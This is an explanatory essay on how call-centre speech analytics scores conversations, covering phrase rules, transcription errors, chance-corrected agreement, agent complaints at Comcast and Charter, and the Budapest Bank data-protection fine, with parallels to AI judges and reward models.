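# What call-centre speech analytics teaches about trusting automated judges of conversations

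## How automated call scoring works and what it shares with AI judges

Call-centre speech analytics software transcribes recorded customer calls and uses the text to produce labels, alerts and scores. Much of the scoring assesses whether the agent (the employee who took the call) greeted the customer, kept to the script and solved the problem. The software is therefore an automated judge, meaning any program that reads or hears a conversation and gives it a score, a label or a rank. Automated judges now also grade AI systems, and call centres are a good place to study them because two decades of use have left a record of how they fail.

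Most large contact centres have moved AI scoring tools from pilot to production, according to *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers* (McNair and Webber, 2026). McNair and Webber work for COPC, a consultancy that writes a management standard for the industry and sells advice on meeting it. In COPC's 2022 survey, *Contact Center Quality Assurance*, 79% of executives said their organisations used speech analytics in quality assurance.

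### What the software replaced

Before software scored calls, a reviewer listened to a recording and filled in a form. The list of questions on that form is the rubric. *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy* (Zweig, Siohan and colleagues, 2006) described the rubric at IBM's North American help desk, which had 31 questions. Reviewers can answer some of them just by listening, such as "Did the agent follow the appropriate closing script?" Another asks whether the agent used all available resources to solve the problem, which requires knowing what the resources were.

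Paying a second person to listen to a call is expensive, so centres typically reviewed a fraction of a percent of their calls, according to Zweig and colleagues. The centres picked calls at random, so reviewers spent most of their time on ordinary conversations with nothing to find. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), by Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar of the vendor Observe.AI, gives a later, higher estimate of under 5%, and McNair and Webber put the share at often 2 to 5%. Even at these higher rates, an agent's rating rested on a handful of conversations.

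The score also depended on who heard the calls, because reviewers differ in strictness. Call centres deal with this through calibration sessions, in which several people score the same call and then argue out the differences. *Call Calibration* (Beres, 2012), a US government guide, recommends sending the team five or six recordings in advance. Everyone uses the same form, and participants take turns explaining where they deducted points while a facilitator notes what the group decides. A new team aims for total scores within five points, or 10%, of each other, and tightens the target over later sessions. ICMI's *Calibration Consternation*, written for call-centre managers, reports that one supervisor described the sessions as "boxing matches". It warns against chasing an identical score, since the aim is a shared understanding of the criteria.

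Some organisations made calibration compulsory. CMS (2006), the US agency that runs Medicare, ordered its contractors' call centres to hold a session every month wherever more than one person scored calls. The COPC standard in force in 2022, as COPC summarised it, asked for calibration at least quarterly, attribute by attribute, against a reference. Checking each attribute matters because two reviewers can both give a call 90 out of 100 while one has deducted points for a rushed greeting and the other for a wrong answer.

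Calibrating the software is less settled. In Amazon's call-centre product, a manager can compare each participant's scoring in a calibration session with a designated expert's, but AWS's *Calibration sessions for performance evaluations* notes that automated scoring is off during these sessions. This keeps the software's answers from influencing the participants, but it also means the session doesn't measure the software. COPC's 2022 rules already asked centres to calibrate their quality-check systems, and *The COPC CX Standard, Release 8.0* (Campbell, 2026) announced a version that goes further. According to COPC's *Key Updates at a glance*, AI systems must now meet the same training and verification requirements as staff, and a centre must remove people or tools that make frequent errors from customer interactions until it has dealt with the cause.

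### From recording to score

After the phone system records the call, the software has to work out who said what. This step, called diarization, splits the recording into stretches by speaker and labels who spoke each. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) describes another IBM system, which worked with internet telephony that kept agent and caller on separate channels. This leaves little doubt about who is speaking. Zweig and colleagues had mono recordings and grouped stretches of speech by how alike the voices sounded, a procedure whose error rate depends heavily on the recording. Park explained that the speaker matters because the word "appreciate" near the end of a call may indicate a solved problem if the customer said it, but may be plain politeness if the agent did.

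Speech recognition turns the audio into words. Its usual measure, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Zweig and colleagues had error rates of 33 to 35% when the software separated the speakers itself. Park had 26.4%, or roughly one error for every four words. Recognition has improved a great deal since then, but errors at this step still carry into every later step, and a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

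The oldest scoring method uses phrase rules. For the question about the closing script, Zweig and colleagues' program searched the transcript for "thank you for calling", "anything else" and "service request", and counted any one of them as a match for the full sentence in the script. Rules like this answered 21 of the 31 questions on IBM's form. Such rules have persisted. Christl (2023), in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, found that the documentation of Genesys, a leading vendor, describes a function that adds points to a call for words such as "perfect" and subtracts them for "ridiculous" or "unfair". The US cable companies Comcast and Charter have also scored agents by the words they say.

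A trained classifier takes the rule-writing away from people. It learns, from calls that reviewers have already scored, which measurable features go with good and bad marks. Both IBM systems used a method called maximum entropy classification, in which every feature carries a learned weight:

p(c | x) = exp(Σ λᵢ fᵢ(x, c)) / Z

Here x is the call, c a possible verdict such as "good" or "bad", each fᵢ a feature, each λᵢ its weight, and Z a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The program adds up the weights of the features it finds and converts the sum into a probability. Zweig and colleagues chose 30 features, 25 of them phrases and the rest general measurements of the call. Many hesitations and long silences made a "bad" verdict more likely, which is sensible on average but can penalize an agent whose slow computer causes the silences. Park instead built one classifier for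 each question on a car company's form. The program then gave each answer points based on how often calls with that answer had earned a good overall rating in 700 human reviews.

A language model with a rubric doesn't need a phrase list or a stock of scored calls. In the systems that Mayilvaghanan and colleagues studied, the model receives the transcript and a question such as "Did the agent acknowledge the customer's concern?" It answers yes or no with a confidence from 0 to 100, and it writes coaching notes on the agent's strengths and weaknesses. It can recognise an apology that isn't on any list, but it is much harder to see why it reached a given verdict than it is with a rule.

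In the last step, somebody uses the score. IBM's 2006 system sorted calls from worst to best, and people listened to the ones at the bottom. Of the test calls it ranked in the bottom fifth, 44% were also in human reviewers' bottom fifth, compared with 20% for a random pick. An error there wastes a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Elsewhere the score goes into coaching, rankings and bonuses, and Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that evaluation scores directly influence pay and promotion. Christl found vendors offering real-time incentives and wallboards that display metrics to whole teams, though documentation of these features doesn't show whether employers have switched them on.

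Greetings and hold procedures follow clear patterns, so software scores them more reliably than it scores outcomes. McNair and Webber give the example of a call in which the agent applies the policy correctly, refuses a refund and documents everything. Many conventional scorecards would record the issue as resolved, even though the customer still has no refund.

### The same chain for AI systems

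Automated scoring changes little when the agent is a chatbot instead of a person. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), who work at Dialpad, a seller of call-centre software, use the same format for both: a context, a question about it, and the allowed answers. For a human agent, the context is the transcript, and the question might be whether the agent verified the caller's identity. For an AI agent, the context also includes its instructions, the company's policies and a log of the tools it used. The judge decides whether the AI agent completed the task and whether it made up an action, and gives five ratings from 1 to 5. Under a fixed rule, the AI agent passes only if it succeeded (or rightly transferred the customer, or rightly recognised the request as out of scope), scored at least 4 for following the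 workflow, and made up no actions.

An LLM-as-judge is a large language model prompted to grade a conversation or an answer. Developers use the grades to compare models, test a product before release and choose conversations for people to read. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) includes an example prompt, which instructs the model to judge three candidate responses to a query using only the text provided. The model gives each response a 0 or 1 for validity and for consistency with the query, then a score from 1 to 7 for completeness and another for freedom from irrelevant detail. Under these rules, an error message gets 0 for consistency, 1 for completeness and 7 for freedom from irrelevant detail. That 7 is harmless as long as nobody averages the scores, but rubrics contain many small decisions like this.

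A reward model replaces the written rubric with examples of preference. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people, or sometimes another model, mark the better answer in each pair. Training then adjusts the reward model so that it tends to give the marked answer the higher score. In the usual formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

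where r is the score. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the person picks A, and a lead of two points to 88%. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good. Of the call-centre methods this most resembles the trained classifier, since both pick up whatever went along with approval in the past, relevant or not. The use of the score is different, because it trains another model, whose behaviour shifts in whatever direction raises the score. Human agents learn to play to a scorecard too. Training does it automatically and over far more answers.

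### Three ways a score goes wrong

A lexical trigger is a word or phrase that changes the score regardless of what the speaker did or meant. If an agent ended a call with "Thank you for calling, and please don't call again," the 2006 rule would have counted it as a proper closing because it contains one of IBM's closing phrases.

Speaker misattribution means treating one person's words as another's. It can result from bad diarization, but also from quotation, which even perfect diarization does not prevent. For example, Christl found "calm down" among the Genesys examples of inappropriate phrases. A keyword rule could therefore mark down an agent who says, "I'm sorry my colleague told you to calm down," even though the agent is apologising for the rudeness.

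Context blindness is scoring without facts needed for a fair verdict, such as what the speaker heard, what came before or what the system allowed. For example, if an agent whose screen has locked a booking says, "I can't change that booking from here," it reads in the transcript like a refusal to help. Park ran into this limit early, because nine of the 24 questions on the car company's form asked whether the agent had entered information correctly in the company's database, which a transcript doesn't show. In a trial of the software, even the two human supervisors had to skip those nine because they had no access to the database.

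A good language model can tell sarcasm from courtesy, so crude keyword triggers should have less effect on scores as models improve, but no model can supply a fact missing from its input.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Counting how often an automated judge's verdicts match people's can overstate how well it judges individual calls. Park's classifier, now dated, is an example. Human reviewers had rated 70% of its training calls good, and it matched the reviewers on 56 of 77 test calls, or 72.7%. The reviewers had rated 54 of the test calls good, so a program that answered "good" every time would have matched them on 54 calls, or 70.1%, only two fewer than Park's.

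The figure to look for is the base rate, the share of conversations that truly have the property in question, here 54 out of 77. Park reported it and still called the result "very promising", with some justification. Reviewers had rated 12 of the program's 15 lowest-scoring calls bad, while a random 15 would have included four or five bad calls. The program was decent at picking out calls for a person to hear, but it was not good enough to replace that person's verdict.

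When two supervisors scored 108 new calls, the system's agreement with them fell to 60%. Park attributed this to calls that differed more from the training data and to a rough conversion of the supervisors' scores from an 85-point scale to a 100-point one. Human reviewers at the company normally rated about 73% of calls good, and two raters who assigned "good" at random at that rate would agree about 61% of the time.

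Park also compared the share of calls rated good, which was 72.7% for the program over 76,460 calls and 73.4% in 3,989 human reviews. Park concluded that the system "simulates human monitoring very well". But similar shares do not imply that the program and the reviewers would agree on individual calls, because rating calls good at random 73% of the time would produce about the same share.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for agreement by luck. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce, and divides by the largest possible gain over chance:

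κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two raters each pass 80% of calls, by chance they would both pass a call with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 85% of calls, kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.17 / 0.32, or about 0.53.

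The same figures look worse to an agent. In a batch of 200 calls, each rater fails 40, but only 25 calls are failed by both. Each rater passes 15 of the 40 calls that the other fails, so an agent can reasonably blame a failing mark partly on which rater scored the call.

Kappa also depends on the base rate. If two raters each pass 95% of calls and agree on 95% of all calls, chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.47. This is a reason to report the base rate alongside kappa.

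Current AI judges show the same gap. Laskar and colleagues tested decision models, which pick from a list of allowed answers and attach a probability instead of writing text. On pass verdicts for AI agents, a model called Clef matched the reference 90.0% of the time and one called JEV matched it 86.1% of the time, yet JEV had the higher kappa, 0.53 against 0.49. Those figures imply that chance alone would have given Clef about 80% agreement and JEV about 70%, so most of Clef's apparent lead came from how often it gave a pass verdict. The two models tied at a kappa of 0.59 against a second reference.

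Both references were language models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so none of these numbers measures agreement with people. Measuring that agreement requires a validation sample, a set of conversations that people score independently to measure the judge's errors. The sample also has to be larger than it first seems. If nine in ten conversations deserve a pass, a random hundred contains about ten failures, which is very few for estimating how many failures the judge wrongly passes.

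## Comcast and Charter: scoring call-centre agents by the words they say

For *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?* in the Wall Street Journal, Bannon (2023) interviewed call-centre agents about the software that scored them and put their complaints to their employers. Two of these were Comcast and Charter, cable companies that both used sentiment analysis to help assess their agents. Sentiment analysis labels a conversation positive, negative or neutral.

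### What the agents described

Comcast ran most of its customer calls through Enlighten, made by the software company Nice, which scored agents on behaviours such as "warm and friendly" and "make it effortless". Chasity Miller, who had worked at Comcast for seven and a half years, scored very high. She said Enlighten rewarded particular wording, including "ambassador", "superfast" and "let me summarize everything we did today", all of which came easily to her. She also thought it was more scientific than the old system because it covered all her calls, whereas a manager had graded only one or two a week.

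Yet Miller told Bannon, "I don't think I'm a better performer." She said many long-serving colleagues just weren't saying "the magic words". Miller was benefiting from the software, so she didn't have the obvious motive for blaming it that agents with bad scores have.

Her examples are lexical triggers. Summarising a call before hanging up is useful because it lets the customer correct mistakes, and an agent who announces a summary usually gives one. But an agent who knows that the announcement earns points can make it and then summarise badly, and an agent who begins a good summary with "so, just to go over that" may get no points for it. Rewarding "superfast" is stranger, since the word presumably describes the broadband and has little to do with how the agent treated the caller.

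A former Comcast agent with a Filipino accent had the opposite experience. In nine years there, she had consistently earned a "highly effective" rating and had ranked among the top 100 agents four years running, which got her preferential scheduling. After automated scoring began, her sentiment scores fell below the required level, although her supervisor said she was using the right words. She left for a call centre without AI. Perhaps the speech recognition transcribed her words incorrectly, or perhaps the new scores measured something her old reviewers hadn't cared about. Comparing a few of her recordings with their transcripts would have been an easy way to test the first explanation.

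Lise Hildebrand Stern worked for nine months at Charter, which sells its services as Spectrum. She has tinnitus, speaks in a monotone and doesn't always hear quiet callers clearly. She said the software marked her down for missing keywords and that she never found out which ones. Yet by her account, a supervisor who played back her calls thought she was doing "a really good job". The supervisor may have been kind to someone who was struggling, or Stern may have handled her calls well without using the keywords. In that case, what Charter called a sentiment score largely measured vocabulary.

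HomeServe, which sells home-repair plans, had a voice agent called Charlie that answered calls and prompted the human agents. It also required them to say specific words and penalised them if they didn't. Charlie once flagged a caller to Johnathan Bragg, one of the company's best salesmen, as wanting to enrol in a plan. The caller actually had a burst pipe and was furious at waiting for a repair. When Bragg read out the suggested line, "I see you're trying to enroll", the caller lost his temper. A rule that scored agents only on whether they used the suggested line would have given Bragg full marks. When Bannon wrote, HomeServe was planning to have Charlie score agents too.

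### What the companies replied

Charter's spokesman said that sentiment analysis was one part of its performance reviews and that employees also received human input. That input may limit the damage a bad score could do, but it doesn't address Stern's complaint about undisclosed keywords. HomeServe said that over 90% of its agents used Charlie's data every day, up from 70% in 2021, and that Charlie's planned suggestions about what to say would be voluntary.

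The accounts conflict on whether the system scored tone of voice. Miller said her supervisor had told her that it measured tone and pitch, and she believed that even an insult would score well if her voice rose at the end. Comcast's spokesman, Daniel Friedman, said the scores came from words and phrases in transcripts. He said the company had originally included pitch and tone but switched them off because they didn't make the scores more accurate. Nice's position changed while Bannon was reporting. Its chief executive described Enlighten as analysing "what is said and how it is said", and its marketing materials listed pitch, tone and cadence. Nice later said it no longer used tone and pitch because they "fail to add meaningful value", and wouldn't explain how its products had changed.

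Miller and Comcast may have been describing different periods. If Comcast's account was already true when Miller spoke, Miller, one of its highest-scoring agents, and her supervisor were both wrong about what the software measured. People who can't see the scoring criteria will guess at them, and an agent can keep believing a wrong guess for a long time if her scores stay high for some other reason.

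The companies deserve credit for dropping the tone measurements if they tested them and found them useless, though neither gave Bannon figures. But dropping them doesn't settle the complaint about accents, because scoring "only the words" still relies on speech recognition to transcribe the agent's voice. If it gets an accented word wrong, a rule that looks for that word won't find it, and the agent can be penalised for the accent.

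Agents also said they generally couldn't challenge their scores, even though raises and promotions depended on them, but Friedman said they could do this at any time with a supervisor or in frequent group meetings. Both statements could be true if agents could complain but supervisors couldn't change the scores. To judge an appeals process, we would want to know how many scores agents contested, whether somebody listened to the calls again, and how many scores changed as a result.

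### Evidence from other call centres

A handful of interviews can't show how common these problems are. In the largest survey, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union, worked with Cornell and McMaster universities to question nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members in 2023. Salaam reported the results to a group of US senators in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said automated feedback tools worsened their stress, and similar shares said the tools did not make work fairer or improve customer service. Separately, workers had told the union that the systems failed to recognise some pronunciations, and that agents could be disciplined for following prompts, which sometimes recommended solutions that broke company policy.

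The union has an interest in these answers because it bargains over monitoring. But its members didn't object to all uses of AI. Tools that helped them find information or helped with training were associated with higher job satisfaction. The survey is decent evidence about stress and perceived fairness, but much weaker evidence about how often the scores are wrong, because respondents mostly had no way of knowing.

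For *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, Pannini and Benassi (2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025. Among agents in telecoms and finance, 81.3% worked under constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis. Union representatives from eight call centres told them that sentiment-related metrics could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores after the software arrived. Managers and suppliers typically assured staff that the software analysed only the technical content of a conversation, but many representatives suspected that tone and accent counted too. Much the same argument took place at Comcast nearly three years earlier.

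According to Pannini and Benassi, many managers understood little about how the algorithms worked. In some centres, agents could ask a manager to review a badly scored call, while in others this was hard to arrange. Agents felt less negative about the software where they could challenge scores more easily and a manager could correct them. This finding concerns how fair the process seems to workers, and software in a centre with an easy appeals process could still score calls inaccurately.

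How an employer uses the scores also matters. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* describes some employers that used call assessments only for coaching and others that fed them into performance evaluations. Workers who got the scores as coaching could take the suggestions that made sense and ignore the rest. Evaluations left out much of what the agent knew about each call, since a manager looking at a monthly average doesn't know why a particular call went the way it did.

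NICE's datasheet *CXone Real time Interaction Guidance* (2024) advertises behaviour scores that are "Consistent", "Accurate" and "Without bias". Consistency is plausible, because software can apply the same model to every call and doesn't get tired. But a model that misses one agent's way of apologising will probably miss it again on the next call, and averaging over thousands of calls won't correct that error.

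Charter's recent public statements are about helping agents and don't show whether the scores are right. *Spectrum Agents Use AI Tools to Strengthen Customer Connection* (2025) describes software that summarises calls and searches for answers so that employees can concentrate on the conversation. Fierce Network's *Charter has high hopes about AI's cost-cutting opportunities* reports that Charter's chief executive told shareholders the company wanted lower operating costs and longer-serving staff in better jobs.

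The dispute has spread beyond the traditional call centre. Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses OpenAI-powered software to grade staff calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *'You Are Being Watched'* (2026). *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) reports that the firm rejected a description of the monitoring as "oppressive and dystopian". Staff graded by any software need to know the criteria and whether anyone has checked the grades against the recordings.

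### How a phrase rule works

Neither Comcast nor Charter has published its scoring rules. Nice says that Enlighten uses pre-trained models of agent behaviour, so the reward for "ambassador" may have come from patterns in past calls rather than a hand-written list. The manuals for rule-based products do show in detail how those products score words, and where this goes wrong.

In the Genesys system, a user collects phrases under a topic such as "cancellation". Genesys' *Work with a phrase* explains that the software first reduces words to their stems, so that "cancelled" and "cancelling" both count as "cancel". The software then gives each possible match a confidence between 0 and 100, depending on word order and on missing or substituted words. The user chooses how strict the matching is. The "Low" setting requires a confidence of at least 65.

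Loose matching is necessary because people rarely say a phrase exactly as written, but it also produces false matches. Genesys' *How do I choose appropriate strictness values when entering a topic phrase?* lists several. The phrase "You'd like to cancel" matched "Cause it wouldn't be like cancelling", even at a fairly strict setting. "I called back" matched "I may call back", which refers to a possible future call rather than a past one. A stricter setting would remove both errors but also lose good matches, such as "Person I spoke to" for the phrase "I spoke to another person". Even an exact match can mislead, since "I don't want to cancel" contains the phrase "want to cancel".

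Genesys recommends phrases of at least four to six words and 20 characters, because the software identifies longer phrases more accurately, though it finds fewer of them. This advice is reasonable for detecting cancellations but awkward for detecting empathy, because plenty of sincere expressions of sympathy are too short. "I'm so sorry to hear that" is long enough, but "oh no, that's awful" falls just short of 20 characters. A rule that follows the advice will tend to favour agents who speak in stock sentences.

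The next step is to combine topics and words into categories. Genesys' *Work with an interaction category* describes rules that can join conditions with AND, OR and NEAR, look for something missing, and limit the search to one speaker or one part of the call. For example, a rule can require a greeting in the first 120 seconds or look for a product name within ten seconds of a complaint. Another Genesys example finds calls in which the topics "Agent Knowledge Gap" and "Dissatisfaction" both occur anywhere in the call. If an agent says "let me check that for you" to a customer already angry about a bill, the call could end up in that category even though the agent didn't cause the anger.

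NICE's *Out-of-the-Box Category Sets* documents ready-made categories for agent performance. The categories depend on who is speaking, because "Look, like I said, I have no idea" is dismissive from an agent but may be reasonable from a customer. However, the negative categories include one for agents who admit they don't know something and another that covers agents who were "unable or unwilling" to help. An agent who honestly admits she doesn't know something can therefore be grouped under the negative categories with one who swears at customers. A different set has a category for agents whom the system or company policy prevented from acting, which describes many refusals much more fairly.

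Some systems then add up points. Christl examined a sample Genesys report on a call of three minutes and 24 seconds. The customer's words scored −30 and the agent's +27, for a total of −3. The agent probably did well to calm an angry customer, but a manager who sorted calls by total score would see this one among the negative calls. Genesys also warned that some of its own example keywords were too simple or short to use. Christl thought this let the company recommend the keywords while denying responsibility for them.

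Phrase rules work well when a company needs exact wording, which is the use that AWS's *Enter a script in a Contact Lens rule for agents to follow* is meant for. If a lender's agents must read out a legal notice word for word, finding those words in the transcript is close to a direct test of whether they did. The same method is less reliable for judging warmth or empathy, which people can express in many ways and can also fake.

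All of this assumes that the transcript is right. HomeServe's British voice agent, Hana, routinely failed to send calls to the department that repaired water lines because the software transcribed "leak" as "lake" in British accents. Bannon reported that the fix was easy once a data scientist spotted the error. Genesys' *Topics* gives a similar example, in which "cinnamon" keeps appearing in transcripts of calls about the cinema. Its remedy is to enter phrases that contain the right word, which makes the software more likely to transcribe that word. But the software could then transcribe an expected phrase when the speaker said something similar.

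People notice a misrouted call because the customer ends up in the wrong place and somebody has to deal with it. But a misheard apology only lowers an agent's score by a few points, and no one later in the process relies on the missing credit, so an error like "lake" could stay in a scoring system for years unless someone looks for it.

### Checking the calls that earned no credit

The usual way of tuning a rule is poor at finding calls that deserved credit but didn't get it. The test tool described by Genesys searches up to 5,000 past transcripts and displays up to 100 in which it found the phrase. The user can open each one, hear the audio and drop phrases that match the wrong thing. But a call in which the agent showed empathy in other words won't appear on the list. *Best practices for categories*, another speech-analytics manual, has a step headed "Test for precision and recall", in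 which the user reviews the calls that the category retrieved. That measures precision, the share of credited calls that deserved the credit. It can't measure recall, the share of deserving calls that got the credit, because the calls wrongly denied credit are among those the category didn't retrieve. UiPath's *Recall* gives the formula as true positives / (true positives + false negatives), and those missed calls are the false negatives.

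An invented audit shows how much this can matter. Suppose a rule credits agents with empathy on 6,000 of 10,000 calls. Reviewers listen to a random sample of the credited calls and a random sample of the rest, without knowing which is which. They agree with the rule on 80% of the credited calls, and they hear empathy in 25% of the uncredited ones. Scaled up to all 10,000 calls, the results are:

| | Empathy present | Empathy absent | Total |
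|---|---|---|---|
| Rule gave credit | 4,800 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Rule gave no credit | 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 5,800 | 4,200 | 10,000 |

The rule scored 2,200 calls wrongly, giving 1,200 undeserved credits for empathy and missing 1,000 deserved ones. These errors almost cancel in the totals, so the rule credits 60% of calls with empathy when the true figure is 58%. A manager who compared only the totals would think the rule nearly perfect. Park's comparison of the share of calls rated good by software and by people had the same weakness.

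Precision here is 80%, and recall is 4,800 / 5,800, or about 83%. The rule and the reviewers agree on 78% of calls. They would agree on 51.6% by chance (0.60 × 0.58 + 0.40 × 0.42), so kappa is about 0.55.

The errors don't cancel for individual agents. Imagine two agents who each take 100 calls and show empathy on 58 of them. The first uses the listed phrases out of habit, so the rule credits 55 of those 58 calls and 20 of the other 42, for a score of 75. The second uses her own words, so the rule credits 35 of her 58 calls and 5 of the others, for a score of 40. Their combined score is 115, close to the true total of 116. But if the centre ties pay to the score, it will pay the first agent more for equally good work, which is roughly what Miller described at Comcast.

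Reviewers who listened only to credited calls would learn that 80% deserved the credit, but not how many of the 4,000 uncredited calls also contained empathy. If 5% of those did, the rule would have missed 200 calls and its recall would be 96%. If 60% did, it would have missed 2,400 and its recall would be 67%.

Checking only the credited calls can even lead a manager to make the rule worse. Suppose she dislikes the 1,200 undeserved credits and tightens the phrases until the rule credits only 3,000 calls, 95% of them correctly. Her sample of credited calls now looks excellent, but the rule credits only 2,850 of the 5,800 calls with empathy and misses the other 2,950. Together with the 150 remaining undeserved credits, that makes 3,100 errors, up from 2,200.

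Appeals tend to miss the opposite error, because agents rarely contest credit they didn't earn. Appeals may reveal credit that the rule failed to give, but they don't provide a reliable count of these cases, because agents complain only when they know about an error and think an appeal is worth the trouble.

The second sample doesn't have to be large. With 200 uncredited calls and a finding of 25%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points, so the rule probably missed between 760 and 1,240 calls. That estimate is precise enough to show that the rule has a serious problem, but not to compare individual agents. To investigate a complaint like the one about accents at Comcast, the centre would need separate samples for the agents concerned and for their colleagues. The reviewers would also have to work from the recordings, because someone who reads "lake" in a transcript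 can't tell that the speaker said "leak".

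## Budapest Bank: ranking callers by keywords and guessed emotion

In February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, over software that analysed customers' calls and ranked the callers by how unhappy they seemed. The authority called the fine a record in its annual report (NAIH, 2023). The callers didn't know that the analysis existed, unlike the agents at Comcast and Charter, who knew that software was scoring them even if they didn't know how.

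### What the software did

The bank recorded all its customer service calls. Each night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated each caller's emotional state. It then listed callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees chose customers from the list, and customer service rang them to find out what was wrong. The software kept each result with the recording for 45 days. This account comes from *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the authority's own summary, republished by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators.

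Besides keywords, the software measured silences, people talking over each other, and the speed, volume and tone of speech, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. All of these can accompany anger, but they have other causes too. A delay on the line can make people talk over each other, and a caller may speak quickly because her lunch break is ending. The ranking was meant to help the bank keep customers, but someone who has already decided to close her account could land near the bottom because she may be calm.

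Mistakes like these do fairly little harm when the bank is choosing whom to ring, as was the case when IBM's software picked calls for people to review. But the law firm CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice recording analysis* reports that the bank also used the results of its analysis to rate the quality of its call handlers' work. Lewis Silkin reports that the bank analysed employees' own voices to measure performance, with no system of protections for them. A wrong estimate could do more harm to an employee with a naturally loud voice than to a customer who got an unnecessary phone call.

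### How the authority found out

NAIH learned of the analysis by chance during a different procedure and opened its own investigation in 2021. It examined the period from May 2018 to September 2021. That start date is when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, so the software may have been in use earlier.

Three years without complaints would not have shown that customers didn't mind the analysis, because customers can't complain about something they have never heard of.

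The investigation looked at what the bank had told callers, whether they could refuse, and how the bank had justified the analysis internally. The bank's privacy notice listed quality assurance and complaint prevention as reasons for processing calls, but contained no substantive information about voice analysis. The bank admitted that it hadn't told callers about the analysis, and said that doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long.

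The GDPR also gives people a right to object to some uses of their data. NAIH found that callers had no technical means of objecting, and that the bank had known this when it planned the system. The software ran overnight, so by the morning after a call it was too late to prevent the analysis. CMS concludes that a company must tell people before the processing starts, because afterwards the right to object has no practical effect.

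The bank had no consent from callers, so it relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a company use personal data for its own purposes if people's rights don't outweigh them. The company has to show that it has weighed those rights against its purposes. The bank cited its interest in keeping customers and working more efficiently, but its assessment didn't separate the processing done for each purpose. That matters because an unhappy customer gets some benefit from being called back, but very little from having the bank rate the employee who took her call. NAIH concluded that the bank hadn't really examined whether the analysis was proportionate.

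In an impact assessment, a company sets out the risks of a planned use of data and what it will do about them. Budapest Bank's assessment correctly classed the analysis as AI and as a high risk to people's fundamental rights. But the only safeguards the bank proposed, information for callers and a right to object, did not exist in practice.

Noerr's *What can we learn from the annual report of the Hungarian DPA* reports that NAIH used this case to make the general point that writing a balancing test is not enough to comply with the law. The bank's file named the right risks and remedies, so it might have reassured someone who read nothing else. To find the fault, somebody had to ask how a caller would use each promised safeguard.

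The bank also argued that its system stored no identifiable personal data. NAIH rejected this because every call had a unique number that could be traced to a customer. The bank could hardly have used its list of people to call without that link.

Another dispute concerned the role of the employees who chose from the list. The bank's impact assessment said that there was no automated decision-making. By Lewis Silkin's account, NAIH disagreed because the ranking influenced the people who made the decision. The firm called this reading questionable. The published list of breaches doesn't include Article 22, the GDPR's rule on decisions based solely on automated processing, so the fine doesn't seem to have depended on this argument. But the view that Lewis Silkin attributes to NAIH is a sensible description of how people use rankings. Employees could decline to ring somebody at the top of the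 list, but they had little reason to look at the people at the bottom, so in practice the software decided that those customers wouldn't be called.

### The order and the appeal

Besides the fine, NAIH ordered the bank to stop processing callers' emotional states and to continue the rest of the analysis only if it complied with the GDPR. It didn't rule that analysing recorded calls with AI was unlawful in itself. CMS reads the decision as a hint that only informed and freely given consent could support similar processing. Such consent would be hard to collect at the start of a call if even a sentence of explanation was too long.

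The decision appears to have survived a court challenge. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, write that a court later upheld it, though they don't name the court or give a date. Some doubt remains because CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025) reports that companies had appealed against the country's highest fines "quite successfully". It lists the bank's fine as the highest, but doesn't give the outcome of any appeal. NAIH's general record in court makes Liber and Bereczki's account more plausible. Of 34 cases that closed in 2022, the authority won 19 outright, was largely successful in three more, and lost four. These figures may be a weaker guide to this case, because a company facing a record fine has more reason than most to hire good lawyers.

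### Whether anyone measured the errors

The audit established that the bank had identified serious risks but left callers unprotected from them. It is much less clear what the audit established about how often the software misjudged emotions.

In its summary, NAIH argued generally that AI's inner workings make its results hard to confirm and that the results may be biased. The law firms' accounts of the decision go further. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* (2022) reports that the authority highlighted the software's "inefficiency" in predicting emotions accurately and considered such analysis acceptable only in rare situations, such as certain kinds of patient treatment. Lewis Silkin says the authority found the technology too inadequate to serve the bank's aims proportionately. Neither firm gives an error rate or describes a test comparing the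 software's estimates with how callers felt.

A regulator can read documents and ask questions to establish that the accuracy of emotion software is hard to confirm, which is a good reason to demand safeguards. Showing that the software is inaccurate requires a validation sample. NAIH may have had evidence of this kind, but the published accounts don't show it, so the case shouldn't be cited as proof that emotion software fails at some particular rate.

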